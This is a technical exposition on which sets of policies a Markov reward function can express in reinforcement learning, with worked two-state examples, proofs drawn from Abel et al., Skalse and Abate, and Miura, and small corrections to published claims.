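# Which sets of policies can a Markov reward function rank above all others?

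## Policies, rewards and what it means to prefer a set of policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent, such as a program that plays a game or steers a robot, learns from rewards. A reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the agent gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Anyone who wants particular behaviour from the agent has to express it through rewards. In the standard setting, the reward can depend only on the agent's current situation and action, not on what happened before. Such rewards are called Markov rewards, after the mathematician Andrey Markov, who studied random processes whose future depends only on their present state.

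In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked how much a designer can convey under that restriction. The designer, Alice, knows which behaviour she accepts. The learning agent, Bob, doesn't know this and only maximises the reward Alice writes. They asked whether Alice can write a reward that ranks all the behaviour she accepts above all other behaviour.

The DeepMind blog post *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021), which shares its title with the paper, gives the example of a robot on a grid with an obstacle in the middle. Alice wants the robot to go all the way round the obstacle in either direction, so she accepts two behaviours, clockwise and counterclockwise, and rejects the rest. A person would clearly understand this instruction, but the paper treats what the task is and which signal can express it as separate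 questions. Abel and colleagues proved that for some tasks no suitable Markov reward exists. This result bears on the "reward hypothesis", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's conjecture that all goals amount to maximising expected total reward.

### Environments, policies and start value

An environment describes the world the agent acts in, without the reward. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a start state, and a discount factor. For the robot, the states are the squares of the grid and the actions are steps in four directions. An environment and a reward together form a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning.

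A policy is a fixed rule for acting in each state. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, so an environment with four states and three actions has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 deterministic policies. A stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state, such as a 70% chance of going left. Policies in this sense have no memory, so the choice of action, or the probability of each action, depends only on the current state.

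A Markov reward R(s, a) assigns one number to each pair of a state s and an action a. Some papers let the number depend on the next state as well. In a known environment, this doesn't change how policies rank, because replacing such a reward with its average over the possible next states leaves every policy's expected total reward the same.

The agent may act forever, so a plain sum of rewards could be infinite. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, prevents this by giving later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes immediately, 0.9 one step later, and 0.81 two steps later. A reward of 1 at every step then adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

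The start value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from following it from the start state. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher start value, so several policies can be optimal. At least one optimal policy is always deterministic. This is a standard result, and the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states a stronger form of it, that a single deterministic policy is optimal from every state.

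### From rewards to points and planes

Start value mixes two things, what the agent does and what Alice pays for it. A short calculation pulls them apart. Write P(t, s, a) for the probability that an agent following the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. Then

start value = sum over t of γ^t × ( sum over (s, a) of P(t, s, a) × R(s, a) ).

Because the reward is Markov, R(s, a) is the same number at every step and after every history. It can therefore move outside the sum over time:

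start value = sum over (s, a) of R(s, a) × ( sum over t of γ^t × P(t, s, a) ).

The bracket in the second line is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, and it does not involve the reward. The policy's visitation vector lists these numbers, one for each state-action pair. The start value is the dot product of the reward and this vector.

The entries of a visitation vector always add up to 1/(1 − γ), since the agent takes exactly one action per step. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) multiplies the entries by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1, like probabilities. This scaling does not change how policies are ranked.

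Each policy is now a point in a space with one coordinate per state–action pair, and the environment alone determines where the points lie. A reward is a direction in the same space. Policies with the same start value c lie on a plane at right angles to that direction (a hyperplane, when there are more than three coordinates), and policies with a start value of at least c lie on the plane or on one side of it. So to rank one group of policies above another, Alice needs a plane that passes between the two groups of points. Milosevic and Scherf describe the set of visitation vectors of all policies, including stochastic ones, as a convex polytope, which is a flat-sided solid without dents or holes.

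### The two-state loop

The problem is already interesting in a very small environment, which Abel and colleagues use and Miura (2023) takes up with a discount of 0.9 in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*. The environment has two states, s0 and s1, and two actions, a1 and a2. The agent starts in s0 and moves to the other state at every step, whichever action it takes. The choice of action matters only because Alice may care which one the agent takes.

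The agent is in s0 at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, which gives 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.263 discounted visits. It is in s1 at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. Each visit to s1 comes one step after a visit to s0, so its discounted visits add up to 0.9 × 5.263 = 4.737. The two numbers sum to 10, which equals 1/(1 − 0.9), the discounted total over all steps.

There are four deterministic policies. The policy p12 takes a1 in s0 and a2 in s1, p21 does the reverse, p11 takes a1 in both states, and p22 takes a2 in both.

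| Policy | a1 in s0 | a2 in s0 | a1 in s1 | a2 in s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p11 | 5.263 | 0 | 4.737 | 0 |
| p12 | 5.263 | 0 | 0 | 4.737 |
| p21 | 0 | 5.263 | 4.737 | 0 |
| p22 | 0 | 5.263 | 0 | 4.737 |

Suppose Alice sets a reward of 1 for a1 in s0, 2 for a2 in s1, and 0 for the other two state-action pairs. Using the table, the start value of p12 is 1 × 5.263 + 2 × 4.737 = 14.737. The same calculation gives 9.474 for p22, 5.263 for p11 and 0 for p21.

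The four points can also be plotted in two dimensions. The discounted time spent in each state is the same for every policy, so the discounted visits to a2 in s0 and to a2 in s1 distinguish any two policies. With these visits as the axes, p11 is at (0, 0), p21 at (5.263, 0), p12 at (0, 4.737) and p22 at (5.263, 4.737), the corners of a rectangle. A stochastic policy that takes a2 with probability x in s0 and probability y in s1 is at (5.263x, 4.737y). The stochastic policies therefore fill the edges and interior of the rectangle, and Alice's planes become straight lines across it.

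### Three meanings of "more desirable"

Abel and colleagues call Alice's choice a set of acceptable policies, or SOAP. The two-state loop has four policies, so she can choose from 15 non-empty sets. The literature contains three definitions of what it means for a reward to prefer such a set.

The most demanding criterion is exact realisation, which requires every acceptable policy to be optimal, and therefore tied, and every other policy to be suboptimal. Suppose Alice accepts p12 and p22, so she wants a2 in s1 and has no preference about s0. A reward of 1 for a2 in s1 and 0 for everything else exactly realises this set, because both acceptable policies get 4.737 and the other two get 0.

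Threshold realisation requires only that every acceptable policy has a higher start value than every other policy, so the acceptable policies may differ in value. The earlier reward function, with its rewards of 1 and 2, realises the same set in this looser sense. The start values of p12 and p22 are 14.737 and 9.474, those of the others are 5.263 and 0, and any threshold between 5.263 and 9.474 separates the two groups. Abel and colleagues express this as a tolerance: every acceptable policy's value must be within some distance of the optimum, here 5.263, and every other policy's value must fall further short. They call the stricter definition equal-SOAP and this one range-SOAP.

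Miura's definition, realisation by several thresholds, allows Alice more than one reward. She sets a minimum level for each, and the acceptable policies must be exactly those that reach every minimum. Suppose one reward gives 1 for a1 in s0, with a minimum of 5, and another gives 1 for a2 in s1, with a minimum of 4. Then p12 reaches both minimums, p11 misses the second, p22 misses the first, and p21 misses both. Miura's motivating example is an autonomous vehicle for which both travel time and fuel matter.

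This last definition gives Alice more freedom, but it also changes Bob's job. Miura takes the minimum levels from constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent maximises one reward subject to limits on others, but drops the maximising. Bob therefore has to look for a policy that meets the minimum level for every reward, which an ordinary reward maximiser does not do.

Exact realisation implies threshold realisation, because a reward that makes the acceptable policies the only optimal ones also places them above all the others. Threshold realisation is in turn the single-threshold case of realisation with several thresholds. A positive result is therefore strongest when it shows exact realisation, and an impossibility proof is strongest when it rules out realisation even with several thresholds.

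### Why a whole set?

If Bob maximises reward perfectly, Alice need only choose any one policy from her set and write a reward that makes it optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that such a Markov reward exists for every deterministic policy. Skalse and Abate observe that the problem would be rather trivial if expressing a task meant no more than this.

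They answer that real agents seldom find the optimum. In a robotics problem, for example, a globally optimal policy is typically out of reach, so the ranking that matters is the one among policies that training might produce. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) give much the same reason in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*.

In the two-state loop, suppose Alice accepts p11 and p12, so she requires a1 in s0 and allows either action in s1. If the reward function gives 1 for a1 in s0 and 2 for a2 in s1, p12 is optimal, but p22, which she rejects, comes second. If she swaps the rewards, so that a1 in s0 gives 2 and a2 in s1 gives 1, p12 is still optimal, with a value of 15.263, but p11 is now second with 10.526 and p22 is third with 4.737. A perfect maximiser behaves the same under both reward functions, but an agent that stops at the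 second-best policy behaves acceptably only after the swap.

Abel and colleagues make a related point with a grid world from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook. The grid is four squares by three, with a goal in one square and a fire in another. The task "reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour, but it does not distinguish an agent that never leaves the start square from one that walks into the fire. Alice may care a good deal about that difference. The simplest way for her to record it is to divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable, though a complete ordering would record more.

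A further reason does not depend on how well Bob learns. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. On their account, rewards are like the words of a language, and they refer to a preference over policies. A set of acceptable policies is about the simplest such preference, since it only divides policies into good and bad. If Markov rewards cannot express some of even these simple preferences, that is a limit of the rewards themselves, whichever agent learns from them.

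These arguments do not support all three definitions equally. An agent that falls short of the optimum needs acceptable policies near the top of the ranking, which threshold realisation provides, but it does not need them to tie. Abel and colleagues treat exact realisation as the canonical definition because it is a special case of ordering policies, the next task type in their paper. Exact ties can also be useful in practice when Alice is truly indifferent and does not want to push Bob towards one acceptable policy over another, as with the two directions round the obstacle. But exact ties are a strong requirement, and a serviceable reward may still exist for a set that cannot meet it.

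### Standing assumptions

The environment is finite, and Alice knows it completely before she writes the reward. She writes the reward in terms of the same states that Bob's policies use. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) considers a more general setting, in which the designer may observe more than the agent does.

The discount factor is part of the environment, so Alice cannot adjust it to suit her purposes.

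Abel and colleagues rank policies only by start value, a criterion they chose for simplicity. It also covers agents that begin in a random state, because Alice can add an artificial start state from which every action leads to the real ones with the right probabilities. A stricter standard would require each acceptable policy to beat each unacceptable one from every state. Abel and colleagues don't use it because it is more complicated, but they note that many tasks that fail by start value also fail by the stricter standard.

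In Abel and colleagues' definitions, "every other policy" means every other deterministic policy. Miura's definitions also include stochastic policies. In them, Alice gives a list of good policies and a list of bad ones, and a policy on neither list can rank anywhere.

The last assumption is that learning does not matter. Abel and colleagues credit Jonathan Sorg with the observation that reward both defines the task and supplies the "bread crumbs" that help an agent find a solution. Their analysis covers only how reward defines the task. This is a little at odds with the case for caring about whole sets, which rests largely on agents that learn imperfectly. A reward could rank every policy as Alice wishes and still give Bob so little guidance that training never gets near the policies she accepts.

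## A single acceptable policy, and states the agent never visits

Suppose Alice accepts exactly one deterministic policy. She can make it optimal in any environment by setting a reward of 0 for the action it prescribes in each state and −1 for every other action. No reward is positive, so no policy can have a start value above 0. The accepted policy reaches this maximum because it never incurs a penalty.

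In the two-state loop, suppose she accepts only p12. The reward is 0 for taking a1 in s0 or a2 in s1, and −1 for the other two state-action pairs. The start values are 0 for p12, −4.737 for p11, −5.263 for p22 and −10 for p21, so p12 is the only optimal policy.

The same reward appears in work on inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that would explain observed behaviour. In a footnote to *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) mention it as a simple way to make a demonstrator's behaviour optimal.

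In the loop, p12 is the only optimal policy under any reward that is higher for a1 than a2 in s0 and higher for a2 than a1 in s1, however small the differences. On the rectangle from the previous section, p12 is the top left corner, and these rewards are the directions that point up and to the left. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the general case, in which the rewards that make a policy optimal form a "normal cone". This cone contains every reward whose dot product with that policy's visitation vector is at least as large as with any other policy's. At the edge of the cone, other policies tie with the chosen one. The cone also contains the reward that is 0 everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

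The 0/−1 reward is a poor way to specify a task in practice, because Alice has to know the right action in every state before she can write it. Bowling and colleagues complain that if a goal is just a policy, there is little left to compute except how to carry out that policy or re-express it. The 0/−1 reward is an example, since an agent that maximized only its next reward would already act correctly. It also transfers badly to changed environments, and Lazzati and colleagues list such transfer among the reasons for recovering a reward instead of copying a policy. If someone moves an obstacle on a robot's grid, a 0/−1 reward still favors the old steps, whereas a reward for reaching a goal square would still lead the robot there.

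### Lists of allowed actions

The same construction works for a larger set of policies if Alice can define the set by listing the allowed actions for each state separately, with at least one action on each list. She gives listed actions a reward of 0 and all others a reward of −1.

Skalse and Abate prove in an appendix that a set of policies is the optimal set of some Markov reward if and only if there are such lists and the set contains exactly the policies that keep to them. A stochastic policy keeps to the lists if every action it might take is on them. The proof requires "optimal" to mean optimal from every state, not only from the start state.

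One direction follows from the 0/−1 reward. A policy that keeps to the lists gets 0 from every state, the most any policy can get. A policy that might take an unlisted action in some state s has a negative value from s, because no later reward can make up for the penalty. So the policies optimal from every state are exactly those that keep to the lists.

For the other direction, start with any Markov reward R and find the lists. Write V\*(s) for the highest value that any policy achieves from s, and Q\*(s, a) for the value of taking a in s and acting optimally from then on:

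Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected V\* of the next state).

The shortfall of action a in state s is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), the value the agent loses by taking a once and acting optimally afterwards. It is never negative, and in each state at least one action has a shortfall of 0. Let the list for s contain the actions whose shortfall in s is 0.

Now follow any policy from any state s. If the agent is in state s_t at step t and takes action a_t, the discounted shortfall of that action is, on average over the possible next states,

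γ^t × V\*(s_t) − γ^t × R(s_t, a_t) − γ^(t+1) × V\*(s_(t+1)).

Add these up over all steps. The last term at each step cancels the first term at the next, so only the very first V\* and the rewards remain:

expected discounted sum of shortfalls = V\*(s) − (the policy's value from s).

A policy therefore falls short of the optimum by exactly the shortfalls of the actions it takes. It loses nothing from any state if it keeps to the lists, but if it might take an unlisted action in some state, it loses something when it starts there. So the policies that are optimal from every state are again exactly those that keep to the lists, which completes the proof. Skalse and Abate give a shorter argument, which is that all optimal policies share the same Q\*, so the actions that maximise it form the lists.

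Under this condition, Alice can exactly realise nine of the 15 non-empty sets of policies in the two-state loop. Each state has three possible lists (a1 alone, a2 alone, or both), so there are 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. These give the four single policies, the four pairs that differ in only one state, and the set of all four policies. Every policy in the loop visits both states, so a policy is optimal from the start exactly when it is optimal from every state.

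The gap widens quickly as states and actions are added. With four states and three actions, there are 7 possible lists per state and 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 combinations, but the 81 deterministic policies form about 2.4 × 10^24 non-empty sets. Exact realisation is probably less rare in practice than these counts suggest, because designers don't pick sets at random. For example, the rule "never step from this square into the fire" amounts to a list of the actions allowed in that square.

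An environment with a single state is the other extreme. A deterministic policy there is one action, so every non-empty set of policies is a list, and Alice can exactly realise all of them. Abel and Ho's informal restatement of the 2021 impossibility theorem, that every finite environment has a set no Markov reward expresses, is therefore slightly too strong. Abel and colleagues originally claimed only that some environments have such a set. For exact realisation, two states and two actions are enough to guarantee an inexpressible set, because there are then always more sets of deterministic policies than combinations of lists.

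### A state the agent never reaches

Abel and colleagues give an example in which Alice accepts only one policy, but no Markov reward function ranks it above all others. There are two states, and an agent that takes a2 in s0 never reaches s1. Alice accepts p21, which takes a2 in s0 and would take a1 in s1. She rejects p22, which differs only in that it would take a2 in s1.

The two policies differ only in s1, which neither ever reaches. For instance, if a2 returns the agent to s0 and the discount is 0.9, both visitation vectors have 10 for a2 in s0 and 0 everywhere else. Both start values are then 10 × R(s0, a2), whatever reward Alice writes. She can make p21 optimal, but the same reward also makes p22 optimal.

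The looser definitions don't help. Threshold realisation requires p21 to have the higher start value, but it never does. With several rewards, the two policies still tie on each one, so they meet the same minimum levels. Even a reward that depended on the agent's whole history would fail, because the two policies produce the same histories.

Yet the set containing only p21 meets the allowed-actions condition, with only a2 listed for s0 and only a1 for s1. The 0/−1 reward built from these lists makes p21 the only policy that is optimal from every state, since an agent that started in s1 would incur a penalty for following p22. But start value measures only the expected reward from the start state, which is never s1. Skalse and Abate define an optimal policy as one that maximises start value, so taken literally their proposition is false in this environment. They allow a random start state,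 and the problem goes away if every state has some chance of coming first, because the two meanings of "optimal" then coincide.

This counterexample is weak evidence against Markov rewards because Alice is asking for a difference that would never show in Bob's behavior. One of the axioms in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) excludes such preferences. Abel and colleagues themselves say their other counterexample is more interesting.

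Alice might still have a good reason to care about s1, for example because Bob could end up there by accident. In that case, her model of the environment should include the accident. Suppose that a2 in s0 sends the agent to s1 one time in a hundred and otherwise leaves it in s0. The 0/−1 reward now separates the policies, because p21 still gets 0 while p22 incurs a penalty on reaching s1. The first such penalty lowers p22's expected discounted return by 0.009/(1 − 0.891), or about 0.08. A learning agent could easily miss so small a difference, but Alice can increase it to about 8 by raising the penalty for a2 in s1 from 1 to 100.

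Miura excludes such demands with a condition called consistency. Alice's choice is consistent if no policy she accepts has the same visitation vector as a policy she rejects. Two deterministic policies have the same vector exactly when they take the same actions in every state they reach, so accepting p21 and rejecting p22 is inconsistent. Alice can fix this by accepting both or, under Miura's definitions, by leaving p22 unclassified.

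Consistency is necessary for all three kinds of realisation, because a policy's start value depends only on its visitation vector and the reward. For deterministic policies, Miura shows that consistency is also sufficient for realisation by several thresholds. It is not sufficient for exact realisation, as the two-state loop shows. The four policies there have four different visitation vectors, so all 15 sets are consistent, but Alice can exactly realise only nine of them.

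### The condition for start value

The allowed-actions condition also works for start value if the lists apply only in the states a policy reaches. A set of policies is then the set with the highest start value under some Markov reward if and only if we can list at least one allowed action for each state so that the set contains exactly the policies that take only listed actions in the states they reach from the start.

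The earlier proof needs little alteration. Given the lists, use the 0/−1 reward. A policy that takes only listed actions in the states it reaches has a start value of 0, and a policy that might reach a state and take an unlisted action there has a lower one. Conversely, given any reward, list the actions with a shortfall of 0 and apply the sum of shortfalls from the start state s0:

V\*(s0) − start value = sum over (s, a) of (discounted visits to a in s) × (shortfall of a in s).

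No term is negative, so the sum is 0 exactly when every action the policy takes in the states it reaches has a shortfall of 0. Actions in states the policy never reaches have 0 visits, so they add nothing to the sum.

This version gives the right answer in Abel and colleagues' example. Any lists that allow p21 also allow p22, so no reward makes p21 the only optimal policy.

The change can also let more policies in. Take an environment in which a1 in s0 leads to s1, while a2 in s0 ends the episode, after which there are no more rewards. Either action in s1 ends the episode too. The discount is 0.9, and Alice sets these rewards:

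| State | Reward for a1 | Reward for a2 |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| s1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent following p11 receives 0 and then 1 a step later, which is worth 0.9. Under p21 or p22 it receives 0.9 at once and stops. Under p12 it gets nothing. So p11, p21 and p22 are all optimal and p12 is not.

With two states and two actions, lists that applied in every state could allow only one, two or four deterministic policies, never three. Here the lists allow both actions in s0 and only a1 in s1. The policy p22 would choose a2 in s1, but it is still acceptable because it never reaches s1.

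In this environment Alice can exactly realise every consistent set. The policies p21 and p22 always behave alike, so there are three distinct behaviours: a1 followed by a1, a1 followed by a2, and stopping at once. These form seven non-empty sets, and each set corresponds to some choice of lists.

Lazzati and colleagues prove a related result for a single deterministic policy and a fixed number of steps. They study how to infer rewards from recorded behaviour that may not cover states the demonstrator never visited. Earlier work required the demonstrator's policy to be optimal in every state, but they require only that it have the highest expected total reward from the start. They show that this holds exactly when, in each state the demonstrator reaches, its action is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the agent would do in states the demonstrator never reaches.

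That last clause means Alice cannot ignore the rewards in unvisited states. In the example above, suppose she raises the reward for a1 in s1 from 1 to 2. An agent following p21 or p22 never collects that reward, so both policies keep their start value of 0.9. But the start value of p11 rises to 1.8, so neither p21 nor p22 is optimal any more.

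## Choosing a different action in each of two states

Suppose Alice wants Bob to choose a different action in each state of the two-state loop. She accepts p12 and p21 and rejects p11 and p22, which take the same action in both states. Abel and colleagues compare this set to the logical function XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. No Markov reward realises the set, either exactly or with a threshold.

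This problem is more serious than the one with unvisited states, because Alice is asking for something she could observe. Bob visits both states under every policy, and after two steps she can tell whether he is doing what she wants.

### If both accepted policies are optimal, so are the others

Suppose some reward makes p12 and p21 both optimal. Then p22 cannot do better than p12. These two policies differ only in s0, where p12 takes a1 and p22 takes a2, so R(s0, a1) is at least as high as R(s0, a2). Similarly, p11 cannot do better than p21, and they differ only in s0, so R(s0, a2) is at least as high as R(s0, a1). The two rewards in s0 are therefore equal. The same argument shows that the two rewards in s1 are equal. All four policies then have the same start value, so p11 and p22 are optimal too.

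The lists of allowed actions from the previous section lead to the same answer. To allow p12, Alice has to list a1 for s0 and a2 for s1. To allow p21 as well, she has to add a2 for s0 and a1 for s1. The lists then allow all four policies, because they can't make the action allowed in one state depend on the action chosen in the other.

### The averages agree

This proof leaves threshold realisation open, since a threshold would let p12 and p21 have different values. To rule that out, take the average of the two accepted visitation vectors and the average of the two rejected ones:

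| Average of | a1 in s0 | a2 in s0 | a1 in s1 | a2 in s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p12 and p21 | 2.632 | 2.632 | 2.368 | 2.368 |
| p11 and p22 | 2.632 | 2.632 | 2.368 | 2.368 |

A policy's start value is the dot product of the reward and the policy's visitation vector, so the two pairs have the same average start value under every Markov reward. No Markov reward can therefore give both accepted policies higher start values than both rejected ones, because the accepted pair would then have a higher average.

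For example, the first reward in this report gives 1 for a1 in s0 and 2 for a2 in s1. Under this reward, p12 has a start value of 14.737 and p21 has a start value of 0, for an average of 7.368. The rejected policies have start values of 5.263 and 9.474, which also average 7.368.

On the rectangle of policies, p12 and p21 are at opposite corners, and so are p11 and p22, so no straight line separates the two pairs. Miura's general condition is that a reward and a threshold can separate the good policies from the bad ones exactly when the convex hulls of the two sets' visitation vectors do not intersect. Here the convex hulls are the rectangle's two diagonals, which cross at the policy that tosses a fair coin in each state.

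Alice can still make one of the accepted policies the only optimal one, but the other then ranks last. Under any reward that makes p12 the only optimal policy, a1 is the better action in s0 and a2 is the better action in s1, so p21 takes the worse action in both states. A perfect maximiser would still behave acceptably. But if Bob is following p21 and changes his action in one state, his start value rises even though his new policy is unacceptable.

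### Keeping to one direction in a grid

Renaming the two actions in s1 turns Alice's task into "choose the same action in both states", so the set containing p11 and p22 is impossible too. Abel and colleagues give a larger task of this kind, in which a robot must always move in the same direction in a grid. The state is the robot's position, and Alice accepts four policies: always left, always right, always up and always down.

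Suppose the robot may start in any square, so every policy has some chance of visiting every square. If the four policies Alice accepts are all optimal, then all four directions are optimal in every square. Every other policy is then optimal too, including one that changes direction at every step. A three-by-three grid has 4^9 = 262,144 deterministic policies, and a reward that made Alice's four optimal would make all of them optimal.

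The random start matters because the robot's position then doesn't show which way it set off, and a Markov reward can't depend on any other information about the robot's past. If the robot always starts in the centre square, its position does show this, so Alice can list all four directions for the centre, only "left" for the square to its left, only "up" for the square above it, and so on. The 0/−1 reward built from these lists makes exactly the straight walks optimal. Alice has to accept every policy that walks straight from the centre, whatever it would do in squares it never reaches, but this makes no difference if the robot always starts there.

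A fixed start does not help with the robot that has to go all the way round an obstacle in either direction, because both routes pass through the same squares. Suppose the obstacle fills the centre of a three-by-three grid, leaving a ring of eight squares. If the clockwise and counterclockwise policies are both optimal, both directions are optimal in every square. It is then also optimal to step clockwise from one square and counterclockwise from the next, shuttling between the two forever. Abel and colleagues explain in their blog post that the right step depends on which way the robot was already moving.

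Alice could reward only one direction, giving 0 for each clockwise step and −1 for anything else. With a discount of 0.9, a robot that shuttles between two squares gets −4.737, and one that goes round counterclockwise gets −10. This reward therefore ranks a robot that never gets round the obstacle above one whose behavior Alice would have accepted.

These failures occur because Alice is restricted to a single Markov reward. She can convey the different-actions task with two rewards, each with a minimum level, or with a reward that depends on Bob's previous action.

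### The impossibility theorem

Theorem 4.1, the main negative result of Abel and colleagues, covers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies and an ordering of trajectories. It states that, for each kind, some environment has a task that no Markov reward realises. The proof uses the different-actions example for all three.

In a policy ordering, Alice can declare one deterministic policy better than another, declare two equal, or leave a pair uncompared. A reward realises the ordering if the start values agree with every comparison she makes. The different-actions set becomes an ordering in which p12 and p21 are equal and both are better than p11 and p22.

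Suppose Alice asks only that p12 be better than p22 and that p21 be better than p11. The first comparison requires a higher reward for a1 than for a2 in s0, and the second requires the opposite, so no Markov reward function can satisfy both. Alice prefers a1 in s0 if Bob takes a2 in s1, but a2 in s0 if he takes a1 in s1. Bowling and colleagues call this the "entailment type" of counterexample, in which the desirability of an action depends on what the agent does elsewhere.

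A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. In a trajectory ordering, Alice ranks trajectories of a fixed length. A reward realises the ordering if the discounted sum of rewards along each trajectory ranks them in the same order. Such orderings let her say how Bob should reach a goal, for instance that a safe route of under thirty steps is good enough.

For the proof, the trajectories have two steps. Alice wants "a1, then a2" and "a2, then a1" to be better than "a1, then a1" and "a2, then a2". With a discount of 0.9, the good trajectories earn

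R(s0, a1) + 0.9 × R(s1, a2) and R(s0, a2) + 0.9 × R(s1, a1),

and the bad ones earn

R(s0, a1) + 0.9 × R(s1, a1) and R(s0, a2) + 0.9 × R(s1, a2).

The two good trajectories together earn the same total reward as the two bad ones, so they cannot both earn more than the bad ones. This version does not involve policies, so the difficulty would remain even if Bob did not follow a fixed rule.

The theorem shows that impossible tasks exist, but Skalse and Abate point out that it relies on one counterexample for each kind of task and gives no necessary and sufficient conditions for a task to be impossible. Abel and colleagues' intuition is that the impossible tasks involve policies whose values can't vary independently. In the loop, for example, any reward that raises the values of both p12 and p21 must also raise the combined value of p11 and p22 by the same total.

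### Changing the transitions or the discount

So far the environment has been fixed, but Alice might be able to change it, for instance if she builds the simulator in which Bob trains. Abel and colleagues state in Proposition 4.2 that for some tasks, no choice of transitions and reward together works, and that for some tasks, no choice of discount and reward together works. As proof, they remark, without working through the details, that the different-actions set is such a task whatever the transitions or the discount.

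In the loop, changing the discount changes only the lengths of the rectangle's sides, so its diagonals still cross. The sides measure 1.333 by 0.667 with a discount of 0.5 and 50.25 by 49.75 with a discount of 0.99.

The proof by averages can fail if the transitions change. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and a2 in s0 now moves Bob to s1 only half the time, otherwise leaving him in s0, with everything else unchanged. A policy that takes a2 in s0 then makes 6.897 discounted visits to s0 and 3.103 to s1. Discounted visits to a1 in s1 average 1.552 over p12 and p21 but 2.368 over p11 and p22, so the two averages are no longer equal.

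A Markov reward function still cannot rank this set above all other policies, because the two pairs have the same average under unequal weights. Weighting p12 by 0.396 and p21 by 0.604 gives the same average as weighting p11 by 0.396 and p22 by 0.604. The convex hulls of the pairs therefore still meet, and by Miura's condition no threshold can separate the pairs.

A more general argument uses a standard fact about policy iteration, without finding the right weights for each environment. Policy iteration finds an optimal policy by repeatedly improving the current one. If a policy is suboptimal from at least one state, changing its action in some single state makes it better from that state and no worse from any other. *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (2013) includes this result as a theorem.

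Let p and q be two deterministic policies that differ in at least two states, in any environment and with any discount. Suppose Alice accepts only these two, and some Markov reward gives both a higher start value than every other deterministic policy.

If p were not optimal from every state, changing its action in one state would produce a policy with a start value at least as high as p's. That policy can't be q, because q differs from p in at least two states. Alice therefore rejects it, so its start value should be lower than p's, a contradiction. So p is optimal from every state, and by the same reasoning so is q.

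So every action prescribed by p or q has a shortfall of 0, which means Bob loses nothing by taking it. Now suppose a third policy takes q's action in one of the states where p and q differ, and p's action everywhere else. All its actions have a shortfall of 0, so it is also optimal. But it is neither p nor q, so Alice rejects it, and it should have a lower start value. This is a contradiction, so no such reward exists.

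The policies p12 and p21 differ in two states, so the argument applies to the different-actions set under all transitions and all discounts. Alice gains nothing even if she chooses both the transitions and the discount. The argument also applies to the two routes round the obstacle, which differ in eight squares, and to the four straight-line policies, because no two of them differ in just one square. It therefore rules out threshold realisation for the straight-line policies too.

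Abel and colleagues wrote that examples like theirs "likely exist" whenever there are at least two states and at least two actions. They do, since there are then always two policies that differ in two states. Such pairs are the usual case. With four states and three actions, the 81 deterministic policies form 3,240 pairs. Each policy differs from eight others in exactly one state, so only 324 pairs differ in a single state. The other 2,916 pairs, or 90%, differ in two or more states, and Alice cannot realise them whatever the transitions and the discount.

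### Some environments or all of them?

As noted in the previous section, Abel and Ho slightly overstate Theorem 4.1 by saying it holds for every finite environment. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2022) keeps the theorem's original wording, "there exist".

The smallest environment that offers a choice, with one state and two actions, shows why the difference matters. It has two deterministic policies, "always a1" and "always a2", and three non-empty sets of them. Alice can realise the first policy alone with rewards of 1 for a1 and 0 for a2, the second alone with 0 and 1, and both together with 0 for each action. Abel and Ho use the looser threshold definition, but their wording is still wrong, because any set that can be realised exactly can also be realised under the threshold definition.

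The mistake is small and can be fixed by requiring at least two states and two actions. The argument about pairs implies that every finite environment meeting this condition has a set of policies that no Markov reward realises, even with a threshold. Abel and Ho's "any" is then correct, and the result is stronger than the theorem they were restating.

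## Accepting every policy but one

Suppose the two-state loop represents a robot going back and forth between two doors. In each state, the robot can close the door (a1) or leave it open (a2). Alice objects only if it leaves both doors open, so she accepts p11, p12 and p21 and rejects p22. No Markov reward exactly realises this set, but it is easy to find one that realises it in the threshold sense.

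Exact realisation fails because any reward function that makes p11, p12 and p21 optimal also makes p22 optimal. The policies p11 and p21 differ only in s0, so if both are optimal, the two actions in s0 have the same reward. Likewise, if p11 and p12 are both optimal, the two actions in s1 have the same reward. All four policies then have the same start value.

For threshold realisation, Alice can set a reward of 1 for a1 and 0 for a2 in both states. The start values are then 10 for p11, 5.263 for p12, 4.737 for p21 and 0 for p22. Any threshold above 0 and no higher than 4.737 separates p22 from the rest.

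Abel and colleagues use this set to prove their Proposition 3.1, that some sets meet the threshold definition but not the exact one. One step of the proof is slightly wrong. They argue that any reward under which p12 and p21 tie also gives p22 the same value. But with a reward of 0.9 for a1 in s0, 1 for a1 in s1 and 0 for a2, p12 and p21 both get 4.737 and p22 gets 0. The step works only if p11 also ties with them, but exact realisation requires that, so the proposition stands.

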